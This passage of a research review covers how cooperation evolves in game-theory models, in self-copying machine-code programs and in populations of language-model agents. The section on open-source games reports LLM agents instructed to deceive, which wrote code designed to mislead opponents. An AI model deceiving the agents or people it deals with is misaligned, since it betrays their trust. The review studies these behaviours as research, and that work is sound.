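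This strategy, *generous tit for tat*, always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability

q = min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3

At this value, a single defection breaks even because the defector gains 2 points now but has a two-in-three chance of losing 3 points in the next round. After a mistake, two generous players return to cooperation within three rounds on average.

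Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) let strategies respond to a player's own last move as well. A new random strategy entered the population about every 100 generations. Brembs reports that in more than 80 percent of 40 runs, the population ended up with *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0.

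If one of two such players defects by mistake, it earns 5 points and defects again. Its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both now earn 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation. The strategy also exploits partners that always cooperate, because it keeps defecting after an accidental defection. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and attracting defectors.

Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against constant defection. It alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn, for an average of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players each earn the same average when they play each other. In the run that Brembs describes in detail, the version that evolved cooperated after mutual defection only about 95 percent of the time, which was enough to push a defector's average below 3.

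In general, win-stay, lose-shift resists defectors only if T + P is less than 2R. When cooperating means paying a cost to give the partner a benefit, the cost must be less than half the benefit. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) calculated how much of the time a population would use each of the 16 strategies that respond in a fixed way to the previous round. When the cost was low, win-stay, lose-shift had a share of 26.0 percent and constant defection had 10.9 percent. When the cost was more than half the benefit, the shares were 7.8 and 26.6 percent.

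### Why cooperation comes and goes

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, when almost everyone in a population uses it, any rare alternative does worse. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy with fixed responses meets this condition when the game is likely to continue for long enough.

Tit for two tats, for example, defects only after two defections in a row. In a population of tit-for-tat players it always cooperates, so it earns the same as they do. A third strategy can break the tie. Mutation may keep producing a few suspicious players, which defect on the first move and then play tit for tat. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player takes turns defecting with a suspicious one and earns 25 points. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection, cooperates from then on and earns 27, so it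 can spread.

A harmless strategy can also make it possible for a harmful one to invade. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion. Unconditional cooperators earn the same as tit-for-tat players as long as nobody defects, so their share can grow by chance. In a ten-round game, each of these players earns 30 points per partner. A constant defector earns 14 against tit for tat and 50 against an unconditional cooperator, so it does better than the rest once unconditional cooperators exceed 44 percent of the population. García and van Veelen report that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded indirectly, whatever the strategies' memory or complexity. They therefore expect populations to move between cooperation and defection indefinitely.

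Baek and colleagues also modeled a population of 100 players that occasionally make mistakes and respond only to their partner's last move. The population moved from constant defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection, but it spent 61.9 percent of the time in constant defection. Defection is harder to displace because tit-for-tat players need at least two of their kind to have an advantage, whereas a single unconditional cooperator has an advantage among tit-for-tat players, as does a single defector among unconditional cooperators.

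Mistakes can also make a strategy more stable. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a fixed strategy can be evolutionarily stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history. Mistakes expose differences between strategies that otherwise behave alike, so fewer new strategies can spread by chance. Cycles are common in these models, but they are not always inevitable.

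Average cooperation can be high even when no strategy lasts. In the simulation described in Runestone Academy's *Results*, 100 agents start as constant defectors and earn 1 point per round. The average score rises to nearly 3 after about 500 steps, then falls below 2 and recovers over the next 500, so stopping the run at step 500 would make cooperation look more stable than it is. The long-run average is close to 2.5.

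How strategies mutate also affects how much cooperation evolves. Standard models let any strategy mutate into any other with equal probability, but *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) found less cooperation under other plausible assumptions about which mutations can occur, in both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with punishment. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), changes in the mutation rate, the replacement rate or the players' memory could switch the outcome from cooperation to defection.

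### Axelrod's norms and metanorms

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defector only by defecting. In 1986 Axelrod simulated two games in which agents could punish individuals directly. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and tested them with far more computing power than Axelrod had.

Twenty agents each get one chance to defect per round. Each chance has a random probability between 0 and 1 that any given agent will see the defection. An agent has two traits, each stored as three bits and ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7. It defects if its *boldness* exceeds the probability of being seen, and it punishes a defection it sees with a probability equal to its *vengefulness*.

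| Action | Agent that acts | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting | +3 | −1 for each of the 19 others |
| Punishing a defector | −2 | −9 for the defector |
| Punishing an agent that let a defection pass (metanorms game only) | −2 | −9 for that agent |

If everyone defects and nobody punishes, each agent gets 3 − 19 = −16 points per round. After four rounds, agents scoring at least one standard deviation above the average have two offspring, those scoring at least one below have none, and the rest have one. Each bit then has a 1 percent chance of flipping.

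Axelrod ran the norms game, in which agents are not punished for ignoring a defection, five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three different ways, but he argued that vengefulness would eventually disappear because punishers bear the burden of producing a benefit that everyone shares. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations. The norm collapsed in almost all of them, leaving agents with high boldness and low vengefulness.

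The metanorms game gives agents a reason to punish, since others may punish them if they don't. All five of Axelrod's runs ended with low boldness and high vengefulness, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are good enough. In the new simulations, the norm was also in place after 100 generations in almost every run, but it usually collapsed as the runs continued.

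The collapse begins because the norm works so well. When everyone is fully vengeful, a defector gains 4 points relative to each other agent, 3 for itself and 1 that the other loses. If s is the probability of being seen, its expected punishment is 19 × 9 × s = 171s, while each punisher expects to pay 2s. Defection pays only if

4 − 171s + 2s > 0, so s < 4/169, or about 2.4 percent

The few remaining defections are therefore ones that hardly any agent sees, and an agent that sees one but doesn't punish it is just as unlikely to be caught. Often nobody defects, and then every agent earns the same however vengeful it is. As in the pool game, selection doesn't preserve a willingness to punish that agents never use. Vengefulness drifts, and if it has fallen far enough by the time bold mutants appear, the mutants spread.

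Galan and Izquierdo then changed one setting at a time, with 1,000 runs of up to 200,000 generations each.

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent | The norm collapses much sooner and rarely returns |
| Cost and penalty of punishing non-punishers divided by 10 | The norm collapses quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |
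| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | The norm collapses quickly and almost always |

Frequent mutations help the norm because they keep producing defectors, which give vengeful agents an advantage before vengefulness has drifted too far. A greater temptation to defect has a similar effect. By the formula above, an agent with a boldness of 1/7 loses about 1.15 points per round relative to the others when defecting gains 3 points, but only 0.15 when it gains 10. Slightly bold agents then survive longer and keep the norm in use. Galan and Izquierdo add that this probably works only because one trait governs both kinds of punishment. If the two could evolve separately, agents could follow the norm without losing points to enforce it.

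In both games mutation can turn any population into any other, so the starting conditions have no influence in the long run. Repeating Axelrod's 100-generation runs could not have revealed this. More runs would have made the norm look more secure, but they could show only that metanorms establish cooperation quickly, not that they preserve it. Galan and Izquierdo defend studying the long run against the objection that real societies change their rules long before a model reaches that state. They reply that a generation in the model has no fixed length in real time, and that whether metanorms can sustain cooperation is a question about the long run. The short-run result was fragile too, because the norm also collapsed early with the weaker penalties.

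### Random machine code with an energy budget

In all these models, the designer decides how payoffs turn into copies. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) left the copying to the programs. They created a population of 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of Z80 processor code, and gave them no instruction that copies a whole program.

One cycle, or epoch, works like this:

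1. Each program receives 24 units of energy and can store up to 255.
2. The simulation joins pairs of programs into a 64-byte loop of memory. Each program has its own simulated processor, which starts at the program's first byte and can read and write anywhere in the loop.
3. Every operation costs 1 unit. A program with energy E₁ performs the next operation with probability E₁/(E₁ + E₂), where E₂ is its partner's energy.
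4. The simulation cuts the loop in half and returns both halves to the population.

A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. An efficient hand-written copier needs only 11 bytes. Copying programs arose from random bytes without any fitness function to select them.

An added instruction called STEAL takes δ units from the partner but gives the thief only αδ. In the main experiments α was 0.8, so a theft of 16 units gave the thief 12.8 and destroyed 3.2. One theft has the effects below, where L is the number of operations needed for copying, c is the energy each operation uses, and ε is the energy supplied per epoch. The figures use ε = 24, L = 11, c = 1 and δ = 16.

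| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not steal** | ε − Lc = 13 | ε − Lc − δ = −3 |
| **Steals** | ε − Lc + αδ = 25.8 | ε − Lc − (1 − α)δ = 9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since 25.8 > 13 > 9.8 > −3. The programs met random partners and could not remember earlier encounters, conditions that normally favor defection. Yet stealing fell to low levels at every value of δ the researchers tried, and also when programs could choose how much to take.

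Jha and colleagues attribute this to the link between energy and copying. Theft destroys energy that a pair needs to run its code. Programs that don't steal build up energy, perform more operations than a partner with less energy, and can overwrite a thief before it finishes copying itself. In one recorded encounter, the thief stole twice and overtook its partner in energy, but the partner had already damaged the thief's code and went on to replace it.

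The thief can also run out of energy. If it steals δ units with every write and neither program has reserves, it cannot finish copying when

2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

With the figures above, this happens when δ exceeds 16.8.

### Tests of the explanation

Constant mutation might have kept theft rare by breaking the STEAL instruction. To rule this out, Jha and colleagues ran an invasion test without mutation, starting from a random population in which 1 percent of programs were working copiers and 1 percent had the STEAL instruction. Thieves remained below 20 percent, and they did much worse at δ = 32 than at δ = 16, as the starvation condition predicts. But the researchers write that they assigned the two abilities independently. If so, only one or two programs would have had both at the start, giving copiers that don't steal a large advantage. The test also didn't introduce thieves into an established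 population of non-thieves, which would have tested stability more directly.

The researchers then varied the size and efficiency of theft and ran each of 24 combinations ten times. They shortened STEAL from two bytes to one to make it easier to evolve and harder for mutation to break.

| Energy taken per theft (δ) | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 16.8% |
| 16 | 31.3% |
| 24 | 7.5% |
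| 32 | 22.6% |
| 64 | 30.0% |

The share of thieves hardly depended on efficiency, at 21.0 percent when thieves kept a quarter of what they took and 20.4 percent when they kept 95 percent. Jha and colleagues conclude that the waste alone does not explain why theft stays limited. The result also counts against the starvation explanation. With L = 11, five of the six values of δ meet the starvation condition at the lowest efficiency, and none do at the highest. If starvation were the main cause, thieves should have been much rarer at the lowest efficiency. Programs start with full reserves of 255 units, so the condition may seldom apply.

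A simpler model suggests that the timing of copying matters. Pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gains 2 units of energy if both cooperate and loses 0.5 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. In each pair, the agent with more energy is more likely to replace the other's strategy with its own.

| Order of events | Strategy that takes over |
|---|---|
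| Play, compare energy, copy | Defection |
| Compare energy, play, copy | Cooperation |
| Compare energy, copy, play | Cooperation |

If players compare after the game, defectors can immediately use what they have just taken. If one player copies the other before the game, both have the same strategy, so cooperators play only with cooperators, as they would in a group of clones, even though the pairs form at random.

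When the timing rules evolved along with the strategies, cooperation took over in environments where mutual defection reduced energy or left it unchanged. Where mutual defection added 1 unit, cooperators kept a substantial share but did not take over. The machine-code world can resemble this last case, because two programs that each steal 16 units once still gain 9.8. Both would have to steal about four times in one encounter before they lost energy.

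### Overwriting a partner counts as cooperation

Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not execute STEAL while copying itself. A program that erases its partner's code therefore still counts as cooperative if it does not take the partner's energy. The researchers acknowledge that such cooperation is not harmless, but argue that it matters because the energy remains available for the partner's future computation.

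After a successful overwrite, however, the partner's half holds a copy of the attacking program, which inherits the partner's energy. If the partner has 100 units, a program that overwrites it without stealing leaves about 100 units to its own copy. If the program first steals 16 units, it gains 12.8 and its copy inherits 84, so together they have 3.2 units less. Stealing helps only if the extra speed makes the overwrite more likely to succeed. Programs that don't steal may be saving energy for their own descendants, much as cloned robots benefit when they help each other.

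The experiment is good evidence that selection can limit wasteful theft without memory or a designer's fitness function, but much weaker evidence that programs evolve to spare others. The researchers could test the second claim by counting how often both original programs survive an encounter.

Another experiment shows that low theft is not inevitable. Programs could now share energy as well as steal it, and they received free energy only while they held less than 128 units. The richer program always ran first. With δ fixed at 16 and each program using its own energy for its operations, stealing spread through much of the population. When operations instead drew on the energy of whichever half of the memory they used, sharing became common.

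### Neighborhoods and paid tasks

The researchers also placed the programs on a grid, where each met only its four neighbors. When every location supplied the same energy, theft stayed rare whether programs met neighbors or random partners. The programs on the grid evolved more complex code and were more similar to each other.

Neighborhoods mattered more when some locations supplied much more energy than others. With random partners, the population got stuck with simple copiers that had little energy. On the grid, efficient copiers appeared in the rich areas and later spread to the poor ones. The population there kept far more energy and had more complex code. This comparison measured energy and complexity, so it does not show that neighborhoods are necessary to prevent theft.

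In the last experiments, programs could earn energy by doing arithmetic. Each had a small constant and an input between 0 and 255. In the solo task, a program added the constant to its own input. In the joint task, it added its partner's input instead, which took more operations. Only programs whose reserves had fallen below a set level could get free energy. The higher this level was, the less often programs solved either task.

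The rewards again formed a prisoner's dilemma. Two programs that both solved the solo task received 120 units each, and two that both solved the joint task received 144 each. If one solved the solo task and the other the joint task, the solo solver received 168 and the joint solver 48. When free energy stopped at a quarter of capacity, programs mostly switched from the solo task to the joint one. Theft rose and then declined. Programs on the grid solved the joint task more often than programs with random partners.

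Two features of the design reduce the advantage of choosing the solo task. Programs lose any energy above 255 units, so one that already holds about 110 gains almost nothing from receiving 168 instead of 144. The joint task also gives the pair the most energy in total, 288 units compared with 240 or 216, and if a program overwrites its partner with a copy of itself, that copy receives the partner's share.

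Cooperation on the task also depended on easy access to the partner's input. When programs had to evolve their own way of communicating it, joint solutions fell sharply and solo solutions became more common.

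## Cooperation evolved among language-model agents

A population of language-model agents can evolve while the model stays the same. Each agent writes a strategy in words, the agents that earn the most stay in the population, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Selection is competitive because each agent follows its own text and survives on its own payoff, whereas the searches for a constitution compared groups whose members all followed the same text. Unlike lookup tables or random machine code, these agents start with whatever the model has learned about cooperation from its training data.

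### The donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave 10 units each to twelve agents running on the same model. In every round, the program paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair, the donor, decided how much to give up. The recipient got twice that amount. Donors and recipients switched roles in the next round.

If nobody gives, everyone ends with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, the first round turns each pair's 20 units into 30. Every later round doubles the total, because the donors then hold all the units. After 12 rounds the average is 15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720 units per agent.

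A donor gains from giving only if later partners reward its reputation, which biologists call *indirect reciprocity*. Suppose that giving costs the donor c and brings the recipient b, and that donors help only recipients with a good record. Free-riders cannot spread against this strategy if

q × b > c

where q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record. In this game b is twice c, so q has to exceed one half. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that give to everyone can still spread by chance and then let free-riders back in. More stable rules excuse a donor that refuses a recipient with a bad record, but to apply them, agents need to know how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. Each donor therefore saw what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back.

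With twelve agents and twelve rounds, some pairs must meet more than once, since each agent has only eleven possible partners. Vallinder and Hughes write that no two agents meet twice, which would rule out direct repayment. The repeated meetings probably mattered little, though, because a donor's prompt did not list the donor's own past encounters.

At the end of each generation, the six richest agents survived. Agents that received in the last round had an advantage, so the researchers ran the game twice per generation, with each agent receiving in the last round once, and averaged the results. Six newcomers then read the survivors' strategies and final scores, and each adapted this advice into a one-sentence strategy. The researchers prompted all agents to maximize their units and told them that the best half would survive. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

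| Model | Average final resources | Change in the average gift per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose substantially in three of five runs | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% | 1.65% |

One first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40 percent. A tenth-generation agent opened by giving 62 percent. It weighted the three donations it could see and gave less to recipients that had given under 24 percent. Among GPT-4o agents, a typical opening gift fell from 20 to 6 percent.

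The three Claude runs that succeeded began with average gifts of 50, 53 and 54 percent, and the two that failed began with 44 and 47 percent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of initial generosity. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if initial generosity made no difference, the two failed runs would have the two lowest initial gifts one time in ten.

In another version, donors could spend x units to take 2x from the recipient. Gemini agents punished in one encounter out of seven and ended up much poorer, while GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Claude's populations did better but almost never punished, with about four punishments in 7,200 encounters across all five runs (0.06 percent). The improvement must therefore have come from the threat of punishment, the prompt's warning that others may punish, or chance.

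The differences between the models persisted when the recipient got 1.5 or 3 times the gift instead of twice. When donors saw only one round of history, cooperation rose less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents.

### Selection or rewriting

The average gift can rise in two ways. Let a be a generation's average gift, s the average of the six survivors and n the average of the six newcomers. If the survivors keep giving as before, then

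change in the average gift = (s − a) + (n − s)/2

The first term measures selection and the second measures rewriting. Suppose agents give 50 percent on average, survivors give 52 percent and newcomers give 56 percent. The next generation then gives 54 percent on average, with selection and rewriting each contributing two points. Even if survivors were no more generous than the rest, newcomers could still raise the average by writing more generous strategies than the ones they had read.

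Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both selection and biased rewriting. In the best Claude run, more generous agents survived in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But newcomers were also often more generous than survivors among Claude agents and less generous among GPT-4o agents. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out such a bias, which could explain much of the rise in cooperation with Claude and the decline with GPT-4o.

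### The prisoner's dilemma with newer models

Experiments with language models test the same idea in other games. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words and translated them into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs.

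A simulation then used a Moran process on 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, until one attitude had taken over. Each agent drew a random strategy that matched its attitude for every match. No agent wrote new strategies during the simulation, so rewriting could not affect the outcome. Without selection, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share.

When each of the three attitudes started with four agents, the aggressive one took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33 percent expected without selection. The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one in the other two. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a direct prompt, an aggressive agent and a cooperative one each earned 1.89 points per round when they played each other, while two cooperative agents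 earned 2.98 each and two aggressive ones earned 1.00 each. The cooperative strategies evidently retaliated, which gave them the same advantage that tit for tat has over constant defection.

But the wording of the prompt could outweigh this advantage. The next table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when eight of the 12 agents started with it. Without selection, it would take over in 67 percent of runs.

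| Model | Direct prompt | Game disguised as an everyday scenario | Model criticizes and revises its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

With Claude, revision raised the figure from 12 to 59 percent with the same selection and starting shares. Revision made aggressive strategies more effective relative to cooperative ones in all four models.

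Mistakes also helped the aggressive attitude, which took over more often in every combination when each move had a 10 percent chance of flipping. Starting with eight agents, it took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs. Zúñiga Bolívar writes that two combinations exceeded 67 percent, but the published figures show three.

The advantage of cooperative strategies in this game therefore held for newer models, at least without mistakes. The ranking of models differed between games. GPT-4o's populations became stingier in the donor game, yet its cooperative strategies took over in 53 percent of balanced runs in the prisoner's dilemma. All these figures depend on one set of 75 strategies per model and prompt. Repeating the Moran process 500 times reduces the effect of chance in that process but does not show how much a different set of strategies would change the result.

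### Larger groups

In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate against a partner that defects. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 4 and 64 whose members saw only how many others had cooperated, not which ones. Three models wrote strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user compared payoffs with another chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. Rare mutations replaced the model or attitude at random. Welfare in the table runs from 0 percent for the worst possible group result to 100 percent for the best.

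| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to selection between groups. If half the users have the collective attitude, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users, while a group of 64 almost never does. In the public goods game, each unit a player contributes also returns 0.5 units to that player in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

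Without selection, mutation would keep both attitudes equally common on average. Selection raised the collective attitude's share above 50 percent only in the common-pool game with groups of four. In the public goods game, it reduced that share even in small groups, though much less than in large ones.

The size of the whole population also matters. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with probability p. The researchers measured what five models earned in mixed groups and simulated imitation among the models.

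Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributed an equal share of 20 units. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and then nothing, for a total of 18. If one such Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents that each contribute 20, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target of 120. With a probability p = 0.9 of losing the units they kept, the Qwen agent's expected payoff is then 0.1 × 22 = 2.2 units and each Gemini agent's is 2.0. In a group that reaches the target with equal shares, every agent keeps 20.

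When the whole population is one group, agents compare 2.2 with 2.0, and the Qwen strategy spreads. Under this selection, groups reached the target in 47 percent of games at p = 0.9, versus 76 percent when the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30 with random groups, agents can also copy members of successful groups, and Gemini's strategy won at moderate and high risk.

Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, including Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents' prompts evolved. Under individual selection the agents ended up defecting, while group selection kept them prosocial. This matches the results for robots with unrelated teammates.

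### Programs that read each other

In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before it acts. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. The best models predicted with more than 80 percent accuracy whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated, even after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code.

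Agents running on Kimi-K2 then wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. After each match, the agents saw the opponent's code and the result and wrote new programs, for a total of ten matches. The researchers defined three types of agent by prompt:

- *Payoff-maximizing* agents pursued only their own score.
- *Cooperative* agents also maximized their score but had instructions to avoid deception and exploitation.
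- *Deceptive* agents had instructions to mislead the opponent where this helped.

The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect colored coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

Deceptive agents were the only type that often wrote code designed to mislead the reader, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers entered each type's average payoff against every other type into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximizing agents took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

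The researchers calculated this result from payoffs they measured in ten runs per pairing; no agents reproduced in the study. Errors in these payoffs could shift the boundary between the two outcomes. Because the researchers asked for deception, the calculation shows how well deceptive agents compete but not whether deception would arise without that request.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents succeeded in the prisoner's dilemma because programs similar to tit for tat are simple to write. Such programs are also common in training data, whereas the Coin Game has no equally well-known solution. The agents directly used their opponents' code far less after the first match, so ordinary reciprocity probably explains much of the cooperation.

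### A shared stock of fish

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that fish from a stock that regrows, consume a fixed amount each round and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. The researchers did not tell the agents how their payoffs depended on their actions, to make it harder for models to recall a textbook answer. Agents can learn from other agents' results, which the researchers call social learning. They also propose rules for the group in plain language and vote on them. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves or after 50 rounds.

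The researchers removed social learning, group norms or both, using three models.

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Social learning and group norms | About 23.0 |
| Group norms only | 27.1 |

The third figure is calculated from the published average of 20.98 for all four conditions, assuming equal numbers of runs. Group norms lengthened survival with or without social learning. Social learning added little by itself and shortened survival when agents already had norms. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents imitated others that did well in the short term by overfishing. With norms alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while those of the other two models averaged 32.3.

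In a separate comparison of seven models, the researchers started the agents with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture. Where fish regrew quickly, the choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in survival and the starting norms explained 2 percent. Where fish regrew slowly, the choice of model explained 6 percent, the starting norms explained 2 percent, and differences in how the norms affected each model explained another 11 percent.

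These agents adapted by reading about each other, and no strategy produced copies of itself. The experiment therefore provides evidence about learning and group decisions, but not about whether cooperation survives competitive selection.

### Training data and supplied goals

Some cooperation exists before any selection. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, contributing only loses a player money when the risk of catastrophe is zero, yet four of the five models still contributed between 18 and 37 of their 40 units. Rewriting the prompt in neutral language changed little. Adding a statement to the neutral prompt that only the player's own cash mattered cut the average contribution at zero risk from 18.0 to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini, but Grok 4.20 still contributed 36.7.

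Models also differ in how they judge others. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested the norms that models use to judge donors. Most model families have moved away from judging donors only by whether they gave, and their newer norms support more cooperation. Updating the model could therefore change the result of a donor game even under the same selection rule.

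Models that reason more do not necessarily cooperate more. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less in a public goods game than some conventional models. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents evolved Axelrod's metanorms, punishing those who failed to punish cheats. But when the prompt made agents very bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with nearly universal cheating, and agents punished those who punished cheats.

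Because models have read about these games, such results may repeat published findings instead of producing new ones. Zúñiga Bolívar's disguised prompts partly test this. When the prompt described an everyday situation without the language of game theory, aggressive strategies took over more often with all four models. This is consistent with game theory language leading models to write cooperative strategies from textbooks. However, the disguise may also have changed the strategies in other ways, and the models had to translate them back into the original game.

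Another objection, from Anagnou and Salge, is that the researcher supplies the stakes in most of these experiments, for example by telling agents to maximize their units. The results then follow largely from the payoffs and do not show what models would treat as important when deployed without a score. An agent that buys supplies for a company might be instructed to get a good deal but also have a trained tendency to please the seller.

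This objection limits what the donor game can predict about deployed agents. It matters less for whether cooperation can survive among agents that try to maximize their own payoffs, since an experiment on that question has to give them this goal. But the zero-risk results support the objection, because they show that stating a goal can change what a model does.

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for whether a shared behavior is a norm:

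1. The agents' behavior becomes more alike.
2. The behavior disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish each other, unless they had already come to follow it without enforcement.
3. Repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different behaviors.

The donor game partly meets the last two. Claude's agents cooperated less when they saw less of each other's history, and they cooperated in some runs but not in others. But this variation between runs may depend on the small population. In a related game, pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word, and small populations settled on different words in different runs. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, because interaction amplified a bias from training. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

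### A control without selection

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of rewriting prompts, though with arithmetic problems instead of a cooperation game. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed only in their prompts. One market fined them for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the model replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rules.

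In the control, the program removed two random agents per round and picked parents for their replacements at random. Each condition had ten runs of 25 rounds.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

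Accuracy rose by 29 points in the control, which had no selection. This rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it was half as large as the 57-point rise in the market that fined errors. Without the control, that entire 57-point rise would have seemed to come from selection. In the other market, comparing accuracy with the control makes the effect of selection look larger, because accuracy fell by only 27 points from the start but ended 57 points below the control.

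The control may overstate the role of rewriting in the first market. The control replaced 480 agents over all ten runs, while the market that fined errors replaced only about 185, so prompts in the control had more chances to drift.

An experimental control matters most when a model rewrites the strategies. If strategies are fixed, arithmetic often provides the baseline.

| Study | Source of new strategies | Comparison without selection |
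|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Newcomers rewrite survivors' strategies | None |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | None during the simulation | Starting shares |
| Willis and colleagues | Random switches of model or attitude | None reported, but the design implies equal shares |
| Huynh and colleagues | None; five fixed models | A model picked at random |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | None; three fixed types in the calculation | Constant shares if payoffs are equal |
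| Gupta and colleagues | Agents adapt during the game | None, because no strategies are copied |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | A model rewrites a parent's prompt | Random removal and random parents |

One control for the donor game would be to pick the six survivors at random and hide their scores from the newcomers. If gifts among Claude agents still rose as quickly as before, rewriting would explain the original increase. If gifts stayed level, the explanation would have to be selection or the information in the scores. A second control could separate these two: survivors would again be picked at random, but newcomers would see their real scores. Newcomers could then still learn which strategies had scored well, but the richest agents would be no more likely to survive.

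## How evolved cooperation fares against opponents and changed incentives

Researchers usually test evolved rules in the same game and with the same partners as during evolution. Two studies from May 2026 used different conditions. One let an opposing group evolve alongside the cooperators, and the other changed the payoffs after evolution had finished.

### Cooperators and free-riders in one pool

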